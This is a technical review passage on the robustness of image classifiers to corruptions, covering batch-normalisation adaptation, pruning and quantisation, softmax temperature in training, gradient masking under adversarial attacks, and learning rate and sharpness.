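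More data may still help when the method stays the same. *TuringViT* (2026) reports a controlled series of runs that trained one architecture on 20 million to 850 million image-text pairs. Accuracy kept rising with more data, most of all on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain difficult photographs without artificial corruption. But each run lasted 10 epochs, so the largest also processed about 42 times as many images as the smallest, and some of the gain may come from longer training.

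Corruptions can also change a network's internal representation even when its mCE is low. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit, such as JPEG compression and changes in brightness. They measured how the edits altered the embedding, the list of numbers that a model outputs for a picture, and judged the models generally non-robust. The edits also made classifiers built on the embeddings less accurate. Fine-tuning for steadier embeddings improved robustness without making the models less useful.

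Two related matters come up later: web-scale collections may already contain the test corruptions, and a fine-tuned transformer proved insensitive to softmax temperature.

### Architecture and size

Some of the newer networks that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested in 2019 beat AlexNet even on relative mCE. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, and in a ResNeXt, each block sums the outputs of many parallel paths. All the networks below were trained only on ImageNet.

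| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

DenseNet-121 is the clearest evidence that architecture matters. It makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones. A Multigrid network and an MSDNet, which both process an image at several scales at once, show the same pattern. Both have a clean error of 24.6%, and their mCEs are 73.3 and 73.6, respectively. The Multigrid network was especially robust to noise.

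Whether larger networks gain more in robustness than in accuracy depends on whether the gains are measured in percentage points or as a proportion of errors. Moving from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-161 cut error by 2.7 percentage points on clean images and about 5.5 on corrupted ones. Moving from ResNeXt-50 to ResNeXt-101 cut it by 1.9 and about 4.7 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the larger networks' robustness improved substantially more than their accuracy. The proportional gains, however, are about equal. DenseNet-161 makes roughly 10% fewer errors than DenseNet-121 on both clean and corrupted images, and ResNeXt-101 makes 8% to 9% fewer than ResNeXt-50. The reductions in percentage points are larger on corrupted images because the networks make more errors on them to begin with.

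In their survey, Wang and colleagues tested popular networks, from early convolutional ones to recent foundation models. They concluded that networks with more than 100 million parameters gain negligible robustness for the extra computation they need.

These conclusions are compatible because they mostly concern different model sizes and different questions. The DenseNets and ResNeXts of 2019 all had fewer than 100 million parameters. Wang and colleagues also weighed the gain against the extra resources it required, so they could call a real improvement negligible. Among the Instagram-trained networks, for example, the ResNeXt-101 with an mCE of 51.7 has about 89 million parameters, and a wider version that Schneider and colleagues also tested has about 830 million and scored 45.7. This 6.0-point improvement matches the one between ResNeXt-50 and ResNeXt-101 in 2019, but it took about 740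 million extra parameters instead of fewer than 100 million.

The limit of 100 million parameters is approximate. Schneider and colleagues found that going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 lowered mCE from 76.7 to 69.0, but the larger ResNet-152 did no better, at 69.3, even though it has only about 60 million parameters. Differences of a few points between papers also call for caution. Two versions of ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet scored 62.2 in one paper and 66.6 in the other, a difference almost as large as the gain from a much bigger network.

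For a fixed budget, choosing good pre-trained weights is more likely to improve robustness than using a larger network. Among models trained on the same data, a larger one will probably make fewer errors on corrupted images, but only up to a certain size, which has to be found by testing.

### Batch normalisation and its stored statistics

Many convolutional networks, including the standard ResNets, use batch normalisation, which makes them rely on statistics from the clean pictures they trained on. After training, these networks normalise with fixed means and variances. Each covers all positions in the pictures and is usually a running average over the training batches.

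These stored statistics don't fit corrupted pictures. Suppose a unit responds to edges, and its values on clean pictures have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If the trained scale $\gamma$ is 1 and the trained shift $\beta$ is 0, a strong edge with a value of 4 becomes $(4-2)/1=2$. Now suppose fog shrinks all the unit's values to 40% of their former size. The same edge has a value of 1.6, which the stored statistics turn into $(1.6-2)/1=-0.4$. The next operation usually sets negative values to zero, so the edge disappears. Using the mean and standard deviation from foggy pictures, 0.8 and 0.4, would give $(1.6-0.8)/0.4=2$, as before. Real corruptions also destroy detail, which rescaling can't restore.

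Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without batch normalisation and tested them on all 19 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last column shows how much batch normalisation raised the undivided average error, in percentage points, with its standard error.

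| Network | Clean, without | Clean, with | Gaussian noise, without | Gaussian noise, with | Added error, 19 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8 | 87.9 | 88.7 | 65.6 | 56.4 | 1.9 ± 0.9 |
| VGG13 | 91.7 | 93.0 | 64.5 | 43.6 | 2.0 ± 0.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 94.6 | 95.9 | 63.3 | 51.2 | 1.6 ± 0.4 |

Batch normalisation improved accuracy on clean pictures and lowered it on all four types of noise. For VGG13 and the WideResNet, noise accounts for the entire overall loss of accuracy on corrupted pictures, because batch normalisation raised accuracy on the other 15 types of corruption, taken together, by about 1.4 and 0.5 points respectively. The effect varied among those 15 types, and the WideResNet gained 4.9 points on reduced contrast but lost 4.6 on JPEG compression.

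The two VGG8 versions give the cleanest comparison, because only they used the same learning rate and method of setting the starting weights with and without batch normalisation. Their difference in average error is about twice its standard error. VGG13 started at a learning rate of 0.1 with batch normalisation and 0.01 without it. The WideResNet without batch normalisation used Fixup, which scales the starting weights so that a deep network can train with little or no normalisation.

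Results on ImageNet are mixed. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, VGG-19 had a better mCE with batch normalisation than without it. But Schneider and colleagues found that ResNet-50 had a worse mCE with batch normalisation (76.7) than with Fixup (72.0) or group normalisation (72.4), which computes its statistics within each image instead of storing them. Removing batch normalisation is therefore worth testing if noise is the main concern, but it doesn't always improve robustness.

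Schneider and colleagues mainly studied a different remedy, which keeps the trained weights and replaces the stored statistics with new ones from corrupted pictures. This needs no labels. When only a few pictures are available, their statistics are unreliable, so the researchers mixed them with the stored ones:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the stored mean, $\mu_t$ is the mean from $n$ corrupted images, and $N$ sets how much weight the stored mean gets. The variance follows the same rule. With $N=16$ and one new image, $\mu_t$ gets a weight of about 6%.

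Even one picture lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4. Eight pictures lowered it to 65.0, and the full set of 50,000 lowered it to 62.2 and raised accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) raised the same architecture's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7% with only about 32 pictures. The weights did not change, so the corrupted pictures must still contain much of the information the classifier needs.

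These scores measure something different from ordinary ones. In the standard test, a classifier processes each picture separately, with no information about the corruption. Here it first collects statistics from pictures that all have the same corruption at the same severity, so its output for one picture depends on the others. An adapted ResNet-50 and the unadapted ResNeXt-101 of 2019 both have an mCE of 62.2, but they are not equally robust. Adaptation lowered the mCE of Schneider and colleagues' own ResNeXt-101 from 66.6 to 56.7.

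The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the corruption types and severities together: ResNet-50's error was 61.1% with the stored statistics and 60.9% with new ones. Group normalisation and Fixup, which need no adaptation, had errors of 57.3% and 56.8% on the same mixture. New statistics therefore help a fixed camera in persistent fog but do little for a service that receives unrelated pictures from many people. They also did not help the networks with the Instagram pre-training. The smaller one stayed at about 51.7, and the larger one got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Vision transformers usually normalise each picture separately, so they have no stored statistics to replace.

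Other methods continue training on the test pictures. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier example of such test-time training, in which accuracy at severity 3 of ImageNet-C rose from about 58% to 64%, and accuracy on glass blur alone from 35.0% to 50.7%. Scores like these also belong in a separate list.

### Pruning and quantisation

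Developers often shrink a trained network to fit it on a phone or camera. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Early results suggested that pruning damages robustness even when accuracy on clean images stays high. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which a pruned ResNet-50 lost as much as 40% of its accuracy on corrupted ImageNet pictures but still did well on clean ones.

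Diffenderfer and colleagues suspected the pruning methods. They applied six methods to five CIFAR-10 networks, removed between 50% and 95% of the weights, and trained every combination five times. The methods fall into three groups:

- Traditional methods prune a network at the end of training and then fine-tune it, or prune gradually along the way. Both lowered corruption accuracy, especially when few weights remained.
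- Rewinding methods train the network fully, prune it, return to an earlier point and train again. One resets both the surviving weights and the learning rate schedule, and the other resets only the schedule. Both gave moderate gains on clean and corrupted pictures.
- Initialisation methods never train the weights at all. They start from a large random network and search for weights whose removal improves accuracy. These gave the largest gains on corrupted pictures, sometimes with slightly lower clean accuracy, but heavy pruning worked well only if the original network was large enough.

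It is still unclear why the groups differ, as the researchers acknowledge. Their best single network was a WideResNet-18 trained with AugMix, an augmentation method covered in a later section, and pruned by rewinding to remove 96% of its weights. It reached 91.24% on CIFAR-10-C, over two points more than an unpruned ResNeXt-29 with AugMix. The two networks differ in architecture as well as pruning, so this comparison doesn't show how much pruning contributed. The five-run experiments are better evidence because they compare each network with its own unpruned version. An ensemble of six pruned networks reached 92.75%, but the system used batches of 100 test images to select which networks to use, so this too is an adapted score.

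Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, also tested quantisation. They fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then compressed them in 15 ways. Their mCE divides each compressed network's errors by those of its uncompressed version, so 100 means no change. The table gives averages over the three networks.

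| Compression | CIFAR-10-C mCE | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100-C mCE | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 85.2 | 100.0 | 69.1 |
| 8-bit quantisation after training | 105.5 | 84.2 | 109.0 | 64.4 |
| Pruning of half the weights | 88.0 | 88.2 | 98.0 | 70.1 |
| Clustering (weights share 16 values) | 89.6 | 87.6 | 96.5 | 69.7 |
| Training that simulates quantisation | 88.1 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 72.7 |
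| The same, then 8-bit conversion | 141.8 | 73.5 | 117.2 | 58.5 |
| All three techniques, then 8-bit conversion | 92.1 | 87.1 | 101.2 | 68.6 |

Da Silva and colleagues conclude that compression generally preserves or improves robustness, but extra training is at least as likely to explain the improvements. Pruning, clustering and simulated quantisation all involve further training, and they raised accuracy on clean images as well as corrupted ones. Simple quantisation after training involves no further training, and it lowered accuracy on both. On CIFAR-10, pruning cut the average error on clean images by about a fifth, from 14.8% to 11.8%, but the error on corrupted images by only about an eighth. A fair control would train the uncompressed networks for as long as the compressed ones.

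The sequence in the second-to-last row doubled ResNet-50's error on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, to an mCE of 201.7, whereas adding pruning before the same conversion gave an average mCE of 88.8 over the three networks. Developers therefore can't infer a compressed network's robustness from the original network's score, and should run the corruption test on the exact file they intend to install.

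## Setting the softmax temperature during training

Most developers leave the softmax temperature τ at 1. Changing it during training has very different effects from changing it after training.

After training, dividing all the scores by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the classifier's top answers and its accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures stay the same, and only its confidence changes. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, τ = 2 lowers the top category's probability from 0.67 to 0.51. The usual method, temperature scaling, chooses the τ whose probabilities best fit held-out pictures, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) calls it the simplest way to correct overconfidence and often the most effective.

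During training, the softmax temperature τ changes the gradients and therefore the weights. An early use of it was distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce a large network's probabilities. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), both networks use the same high temperature during this training, and the small one uses τ = 1 afterwards.

### Two effects on the gradient

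With a temperature, the cross-entropy loss for a picture of category $y$ is

$$\ell=-\ln p_y=-\frac{z_y}{\tau}+\ln\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}$$

Take the derivative with respect to one score, $z_k$. The second term contributes $p_k/\tau$, and the first contributes $-1/\tau$ if $k$ is the correct category. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k}=\frac{1}{\tau}\big(p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=y]\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others.

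The factor $1/\tau$ makes steps smaller at high temperatures. The probabilities also change, and they determine how training divides its effort among the wrong categories. For two wrong categories $a$ and $b$, the ratio of the derivatives is $e^{(z_a-z_b)/\tau}$, which approaches 1 as τ rises. Suppose that the scores are 6, 4 and 0 and the first category is correct:

| τ | Probabilities | Derivatives | Weight on the two wrong categories |
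|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.879, 0.119, 0.002 | −0.121, 0.119, 0.002 | 55 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.422, 0.346, 0.232 | −0.058, 0.035, 0.023 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.342, 0.335, 0.322 | −0.0066, 0.0034, 0.0032 | 1.04 to 1 |

At τ = 1, the step lowers the second category's score and barely changes the third's. At τ = 10, the third category's derivative is about ten times larger than at τ = 1, despite the factor of $1/10$. The derivative for the correct category only halves, because the classifier is less confident at τ = 10, so its error is larger.

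This comparison keeps the scores fixed, but they change during training. *Softmax Tempering for Training Neural Machine Translation Models* (2020) points out that training at a high temperature makes the scores grow to counter it. If they grow tenfold, to 60, 40 and 0, the probabilities at τ = 10 are the same as in the table's first row, and the ratio is 55 to 1 again. The weighting is therefore most equal early in training.

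### Results on corrupted pictures

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained ResNet-50 from random weights at eight temperatures, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and decayed on a cosine schedule. They tested every network at τ = 1, on clean images and on images corrupted at severity 3. The table gives accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

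| τ | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10-C | Gap | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100-C | Gap | Tiny ImageNet clean | Tiny ImageNet-C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.05 | 73.31 | 16.7 | 70.39 | 44.52 | 25.9 | 54.53 | 12.63 | 41.9 |
| 0.5 | 94.17 | 72.51 | 21.7 | 74.79 | 45.41 | 29.4 | 61.07 | 18.55 | 42.5 |
| 1 | 94.26 | 72.53 | 21.7 | 74.58 | 46.47 | 28.1 | 62.93 | 18.66 | 44.3 |
| 10 | 95.41 | 73.94 | 21.5 | 78.21 | 50.67 | 27.5 | 64.70 | 21.66 | 43.0 |
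| 30 | 95.26 | 74.93 | 20.3 | 78.27 | 50.17 | 28.1 | 63.60 | 21.30 | 42.3 |
| 50 | 94.92 | 74.44 | 20.5 | 77.97 | 49.87 | 28.1 | 62.85 | 20.40 | 42.5 |
| 70 | 95.05 | 74.26 | 20.8 | 77.20 | 49.61 | 27.6 | 62.14 | 20.57 | 41.6 |
| 100 | 95.05 | 73.08 | 22.0 | 77.14 | 49.31 | 27.8 | 61.46 | 18.82 | 42.6 |

These severity-3 figures are not comparable with standard scores.

Raising the softmax temperature from τ = 1 to τ = 10 increased accuracy on corrupted pictures by 4.20 points on CIFAR-100-C and 3.00 on Tiny ImageNet-C. Accuracy on clean pictures also rose, by 3.63 and 1.77 points, so the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy shrank by only 0.57 and 1.23 points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 1.15 points on clean pictures and 1.41 on corrupted ones.

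Even the remaining gain may come from a generally better classifier, because the larger DenseNet in the previous section also gained more points on corrupted pictures than on clean ones. The best evidence for a benefit to robustness beyond general accuracy comes from Tiny ImageNet. At τ = 50 and τ = 70, clean accuracy was 0.08 and 0.79 points lower than at τ = 1, but accuracy on corrupted pictures was 1.74 and 1.91 points higher.

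The main table in the paper doesn't report the variation across seeds. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain on CIFAR-100-C, because all five temperatures from 10 to 100 scored at least 2.8 points above τ = 1. The evidence on CIFAR-10-C is weaker. Gains there ranged from 0.6 to 2.4 points, and even τ = 0.1, which lowered clean accuracy by four points, scored 0.8 points above τ = 1.

Xuan and colleagues also fine-tuned a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. Temperature made little difference. Raising τ from 1 to 10 changed the model's accuracy from 92.21% to 92.19% on CIFAR-10-C and left it at 75.5% on CIFAR-100-C. At τ = 100, accuracy was slightly lower, at 91.56% on CIFAR-10-C and 73.47% on CIFAR-100-C.

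### Balanced learning or a different step size

Xuan and colleagues attribute the gains to more balanced learning. At a low temperature, training concentrates on misclassified images and on the highest-scoring wrong category. The network's features are still poor early in training, so these concentrated updates can go in a harmful direction. A high temperature spreads the updates over all categories, so a few bad directions do less damage.

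A change in step size is another possible explanation. The factor $1/\tau$ shrinks both the gradient and the effect of any change in the scores on the probabilities. *Temperature check* (Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines an effective learning rate, $\eta/\tau^2$. Networks with the same effective rate and the same initial scores after division by τ learned at the same pace early in training. With η = 0.1, the effective rate is 0.1 at τ = 1 and 0.001 at τ = 10, so an experiment that changes only τ also changes the effective rate.

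Xuan and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by training ResNet-50 at learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01, with six seeds for each setting. At both rates, τ = 50 gave a lower final error than τ = 0.5 or τ = 1. All three temperatures gave higher errors at the lower rate, so τ = 1 probably didn't do worse than τ = 50 just because 0.1 was far too high for it. But two learning rates are too few to find the best one for each temperature, and these errors are for clean images only.

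The best learning rate probably depends on temperature. Agarwala and colleagues found that it grew in proportion to τ in wide ResNets without batch normalisation. If ResNet-50 behaves similarly, 0.1 cannot be the best rate for both τ = 1 and τ = 50. It could be too high for τ = 1, though the runs at 0.01 make that less likely. Or it could be too low for τ = 50, in which case high temperatures help more than the main table shows.

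Multiplying the loss by τ, as the translation researchers did, would help to separate the explanations, because it cancels the $1/\tau$ in the gradient but keeps the more equal weighting. If corruption accuracy still rose with τ, balanced learning would be a more convincing explanation.

Xuan and colleagues suggest that the transformer barely responded to temperature because pre-training had already given it good features. However, they also trained it with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size and so removes most of the $1/\tau$ factor. The two experiments differed in architecture, starting weights and update rule, and any of these could explain the transformer's weak response.

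Other work suggests that the best temperature depends on the network. Agarwala and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet at τ ≈ 3.3 and raised clean accuracy from 76.51% to 77.37%. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident, reached 77.17%. On CIFAR-10, the best temperature for their wide ResNets was about 100 without batch normalisation but about 0.1 with it. The result with batch normalisation conflicts with the findings of Xuan and colleagues, whose batch-normalised ResNet-50 had its lowest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at τ = 0.1. Balanced learning alone cannot explain why a low temperature would be best for one batch-normalised ResNet and worst for another.

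A high temperature may also change what the hidden layers learn. In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) divided networks' outputs by constants from very small to very large. Networks with a small constant mostly recombined the features they started with, while those with a large constant changed them substantially. Large constants usually matched or beat a constant of 1 if training was long enough and the learning rate suited the constant. However, these networks were trained on new images at every step, and earlier studies that reused a fixed training set, as Xuan and colleagues did, had found that large constants lowered performance.

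Training at a high temperature may make a network's features less useful for other tasks. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, found that high temperatures compress a network's representation into fewer independent directions. They compared ordinary networks with ones whose scores, after any division by τ, started out small, as they do at a high temperature. For ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, the scores had 99 independent directions in the ordinary network and 72 in the compressed one. They then trained linear probes on each layer to classify pictures from a different dataset. The last layer's probe was 16% less accurate than the best layer's in the ordinary network, and 51% less accurate in the compressed one.

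This is consistent with the corruption results, because fog doesn't change a picture's category, but the probes had to learn new categories. A network can separate the categories it was trained on well and still discard details that another task needs. The finding matters most to developers who plan to use the network's weights as a starting point for further training.

For a convolutional network trained from scratch, τ = 10 is a sensible value to test against the default of τ = 1, with the learning rate tuned separately at each temperature. Xuan and colleagues recommend 30 to 70, but accuracy on corrupted images peaked at τ = 10 on two of their three datasets. *Analytical Softmax Temperature Setting from Feature Dimensions for Model- and Domain-Robust Classification* (2025) proposes a formula for setting the temperature without a search, but it requires an extra batch normalisation layer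 before the output. For a pre-trained transformer, there is little reason to change the default.

A network trained at τ = 10 will usually be badly overconfident if its developer switches to τ = 1 after training, because its scores have grown. The developer should either keep dividing the scores by 10 or fit a new temperature on held-out images.

### Why one attack seems to fail

The largest numbers in the paper concern adversarial attacks. Xuan and colleagues used 20-step PGD and the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack. Both could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy under attack, in per cent.

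| τ in training | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, C&W | Tiny ImageNet, PGD | Tiny ImageNet, C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 19.19 | 0 | 19.09 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 39.79 | 2.59 | 23.88 |
| 30 | 91.09 | 43.35 | 49.45 | 26.50 |
| 100 | 94.29 | 37.32 | 54.60 | 32.71 |

The most likely reason for the jump under PGD is gradient masking, in which an attack receives useless gradients although the classifier is still easy to fool. Suppose an ordinary network scores the correct category 3.5 points above the second-highest category. If training at τ = 30 makes the scores 30 times larger, the lead becomes 105 points. When the attack then runs at τ = 1, the second category's probability is about $e^{-105}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the correct category's probability rounds to exactly 1. Every derivative is then zero, so PGD cannot move from its starting point. Masking cannot inflate the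 results on noise or fog, because those corruptions do not use gradients.

At τ = 10, the same lead would be 35 points and the rival's probability about $6\times10^{-16}$. That still leaves a nonzero gradient, and PGD uses only its sign. This fits the sudden change between τ = 10 and τ = 30. The pre-trained transformer already kept 89.07% accuracy under PGD at τ = 10 on CIFAR-10, as expected if its leads were larger to begin with.

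The C&W attack skips the softmax. It tries to increase

$$\max_{i\neq y} z_i-z_y$$

which is the highest wrong score minus the correct one. The gradient of this difference does not vanish when the softmax saturates, so the attack fools many pictures that PGD leaves unchanged. Even so, 43% is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy at τ = 30, and the true figure may be much lower. On the ordinary network, this version of C&W left 19% of pictures correctly classified, while PGD left none.

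Xuan and colleagues offer a different explanation. They found that high temperatures place a picture's features at nearly equal distances from all the wrong categories. They argue that PGD then has no clear direction because it is pulled towards all of these categories at once. They also write that evaluating at τ = 1 avoids weakening the attack gradients. However, τ = 1 saturates the softmax in networks with enlarged scores.

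Their account also does not fit the gradient formula well. In exact arithmetic, the derivative for the correct category is equal in size to the sum of those for the wrong categories (−0.121 against 0.119 and 0.002 in the earlier example). PGD therefore has a direction that lowers the correct score even when no wrong category stands out, unless rounding removes it.

The researchers concede that their networks are not robust to targeted attacks, which try to produce one chosen wrong category and so do not have to average over the alternatives. They treat this as a limit on the kind of attack the networks resist, but adversarial robustness depends on the worst allowed perturbation, however the attacker finds it. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer can try each wrong category in turn.

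A direct test for gradient masking is to divide the scores by the training temperature before computing the attack's gradient. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes a similar test on a defended CIFAR-10 classifier. Almost all of its gradient entries were zero at first, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD far more effective. Another classifier in the same study kept about 86% accuracy under PGD with the cross-entropy loss but less than 2% with the C&W loss. Sometimes the scores need to be larger instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) reports multiplying a classifier's scores by 10 to obtain a stronger gradient.

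Xuan and colleagues also tried a high temperature in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They applied τ to the loss on clean pictures and left the loss on attacked pictures at τ = 1. Accuracy under PGD rose from 42.63% at τ = 1 to 49.16% at τ = 70, while clean accuracy fell from 85.67% to 84.28%. Masking is less likely here because the loss on attacked pictures should discourage very large scores, but they report results only for PGD.

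### The precedent of defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, a well-known defence, had already failed for the same reason. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. A first network trains at a high temperature and labels the training images with its probabilities. A second network of the same size then trains on those labels at the same temperature, but runs at τ = 1 after training. On one network, the defence cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. The researchers attributed this to gradients shrinking by a factor of $10^{30}$.

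Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, reimplemented defensive distillation for handwritten digits with a temperature of 100. The average total size of an image's scores rose from 5.8 in an ordinary network to 482 in the distilled one. Carlini and Wagner modified the attack to divide the scores by 100 and choose pixels differently. It made the distilled network output the chosen wrong digit for 96.4% of images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, although its design favoured distilled networks.

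Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), tested temperatures from 1 to 100 with a stronger attack. The average size of the perturbation needed to fool the network had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). FGSM, the single-step attack, still failed after the researchers divided the scores by the temperature, for reasons that remained unexplained. An attack's failure after rescaling therefore doesn't prove robustness either.

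### Illusory and real gains in text classifiers

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that training text classifiers at a high temperature can produce both a real and an illusory gain in adversarial robustness. They first made a trained classifier of film reviews extremely overconfident by lowering its temperature, which could not change any of its answers. Its accuracy under an attack that alters individual characters still rose from 20% to 66%, but fell back to 22% when the attacker corrected the temperature before searching for changes.

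Raina and colleagues then trained classifiers at τ = 200 and made the same correction before each attack. Accuracy under the character attack was 35%, compared with 21% for training at τ = 1. Under three attacks that replace words, accuracy was 3 to 10 points higher than for training at τ = 1. Clean accuracy fell by one point. They suggest that training at a high temperature pushes the scores of different categories further apart, which makes the answer harder to change.

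The same may be true of some image classifiers, but text attacks, unlike image attacks, replace whole words or characters, and the experiments on handwritten digits found no such benefit. For the ResNet-50 trained at τ = 30, the rise from 19% to 43% under C&W could include a real gain. Testing it using PGD with rescaled scores and targeted attacks on every wrong category would show how much of the rise remains.

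## Setting the learning rate, weight decay and batch size

Changing the softmax temperature also changes the effective learning rate, so some of the gains in the previous section may be due to the change in learning rate. The learning rate, momentum, weight decay and batch size together determine how far each step moves the weights and how much chance affects its direction.

These settings also influence which solution training finds. Many sets of weights can fit the same training images perfectly, but they differ in sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Researchers have long suspected that flat solutions, where the loss hardly rises, are more accurate on altered images. Recent experiments give clearer evidence that a higher learning rate improves robustness than that flatness is the reason.

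### How step size limits sharpness

Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is roughly $\tfrac12 hw^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the minimum and $h$ is the curvature. The gradient is $hw$, so a plain step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta h)\,w_t$$

If the curvature $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. Training therefore cannot settle in a valley with curvature above 20 when $\eta=0.1$, or above 2,000 when $\eta=0.001$. A large learning rate rules out the sharpest solutions, while a small one allows both sharp and flat solutions.

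*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) cites earlier findings that sharpness scales inversely with the learning rate when every step uses the whole training set, and approximately so with small batches. Momentum and random batches change the exact limit on sharpness.

The gradient is an average over the batch, so smaller batches make it noisier, and the noise tends to push the weights out of narrow valleys. According to the same earlier work, sharpness tends to fall as the learning rate divided by the batch size rises. Halving the batch size therefore has a similar effect to doubling the learning rate. Momentum also enlarges the steps. With a steady gradient, steps at $m=0.99$ eventually become ten times as long as at the usual $m=0.9$.

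Weight decay acts partly through step size too. In a layer followed by batch normalisation, halving all the weights leaves the output unchanged but doubles the gradient, so the next step is four times as large relative to the weights. Weight decay keeps these weights small, so the relative steps stay large. In the last layer, it limits how large the scores can grow, which makes the classifier less confident.

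### Why flat weights might help with damaged pictures

A unit multiplies each input by a weight, so making the input 10% larger has the same effect as making the weight 10% larger. If the loss stays low when the weights change by 10%, it should also stay low for some input changes of that size. However, a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in the picture, so changing a weight can reproduce the effect of an overall change in brightness, but not of noise that differs from pixel to pixel.

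There is also some direct evidence. Zimmer and Karame computed how sharply the loss curves when the pixels change, instead of the weights, for 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. The largest curvature rose as the learning rate fell. This matters for noise because, if $\delta$ is weak random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x+\delta)\big]-\ell(x)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2\,\ell(x)\big)$$

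The gradient's effect averages out over random noise, so this formula includes the trace (the sum of the curvatures) but not the gradient. The largest curvature is only one term in that sum, and the approximation fails for strong noise, so the measurement is suggestive but not conclusive.

Sharpness in the weights is hard to measure because the same classifier can look flat or sharp depending on how its weights are scaled. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by a weight of 1, set negative values to zero and multiply the result by another weight of 1. Changing the weights to 100 and 0.01 leaves every output the same, but adding 0.01 to the last weight now doubles the output, whereas before it raised the output by 1%.

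Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, avoid this problem with adaptive sharpness, which scales the allowed change to the size of each weight:

$$S_{\max}^{\rho}(w)=\mathbb{E}_{B}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta/|w|\|_p\le\rho} L_B(w+\Delta)-L_B(w)\Big]$$

Here $L_B$ is the average loss on a batch $B$ of training pictures, $\Delta$ is the change to the weights, and the division is done separately for each weight. With $p=\infty$ and $\rho=0.002$, every weight can change by up to 0.2% of its own size. Both versions of the tiny network now have the same sharpness.

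### Training for flatness with SAM and DAMP

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flat solutions directly. It tries to minimise the highest loss within a radius $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(x,w+\Delta)\big]$$

This resembles adversarial training, except that the attack changes the weights and not the picture. Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so each step approximates it:

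1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the batch's loss at the current weights $w$.
2. Move uphill to $w+\rho\,g/\|g\|$.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point.
4. Return to $w$ and use the new gradient for the ordinary update.

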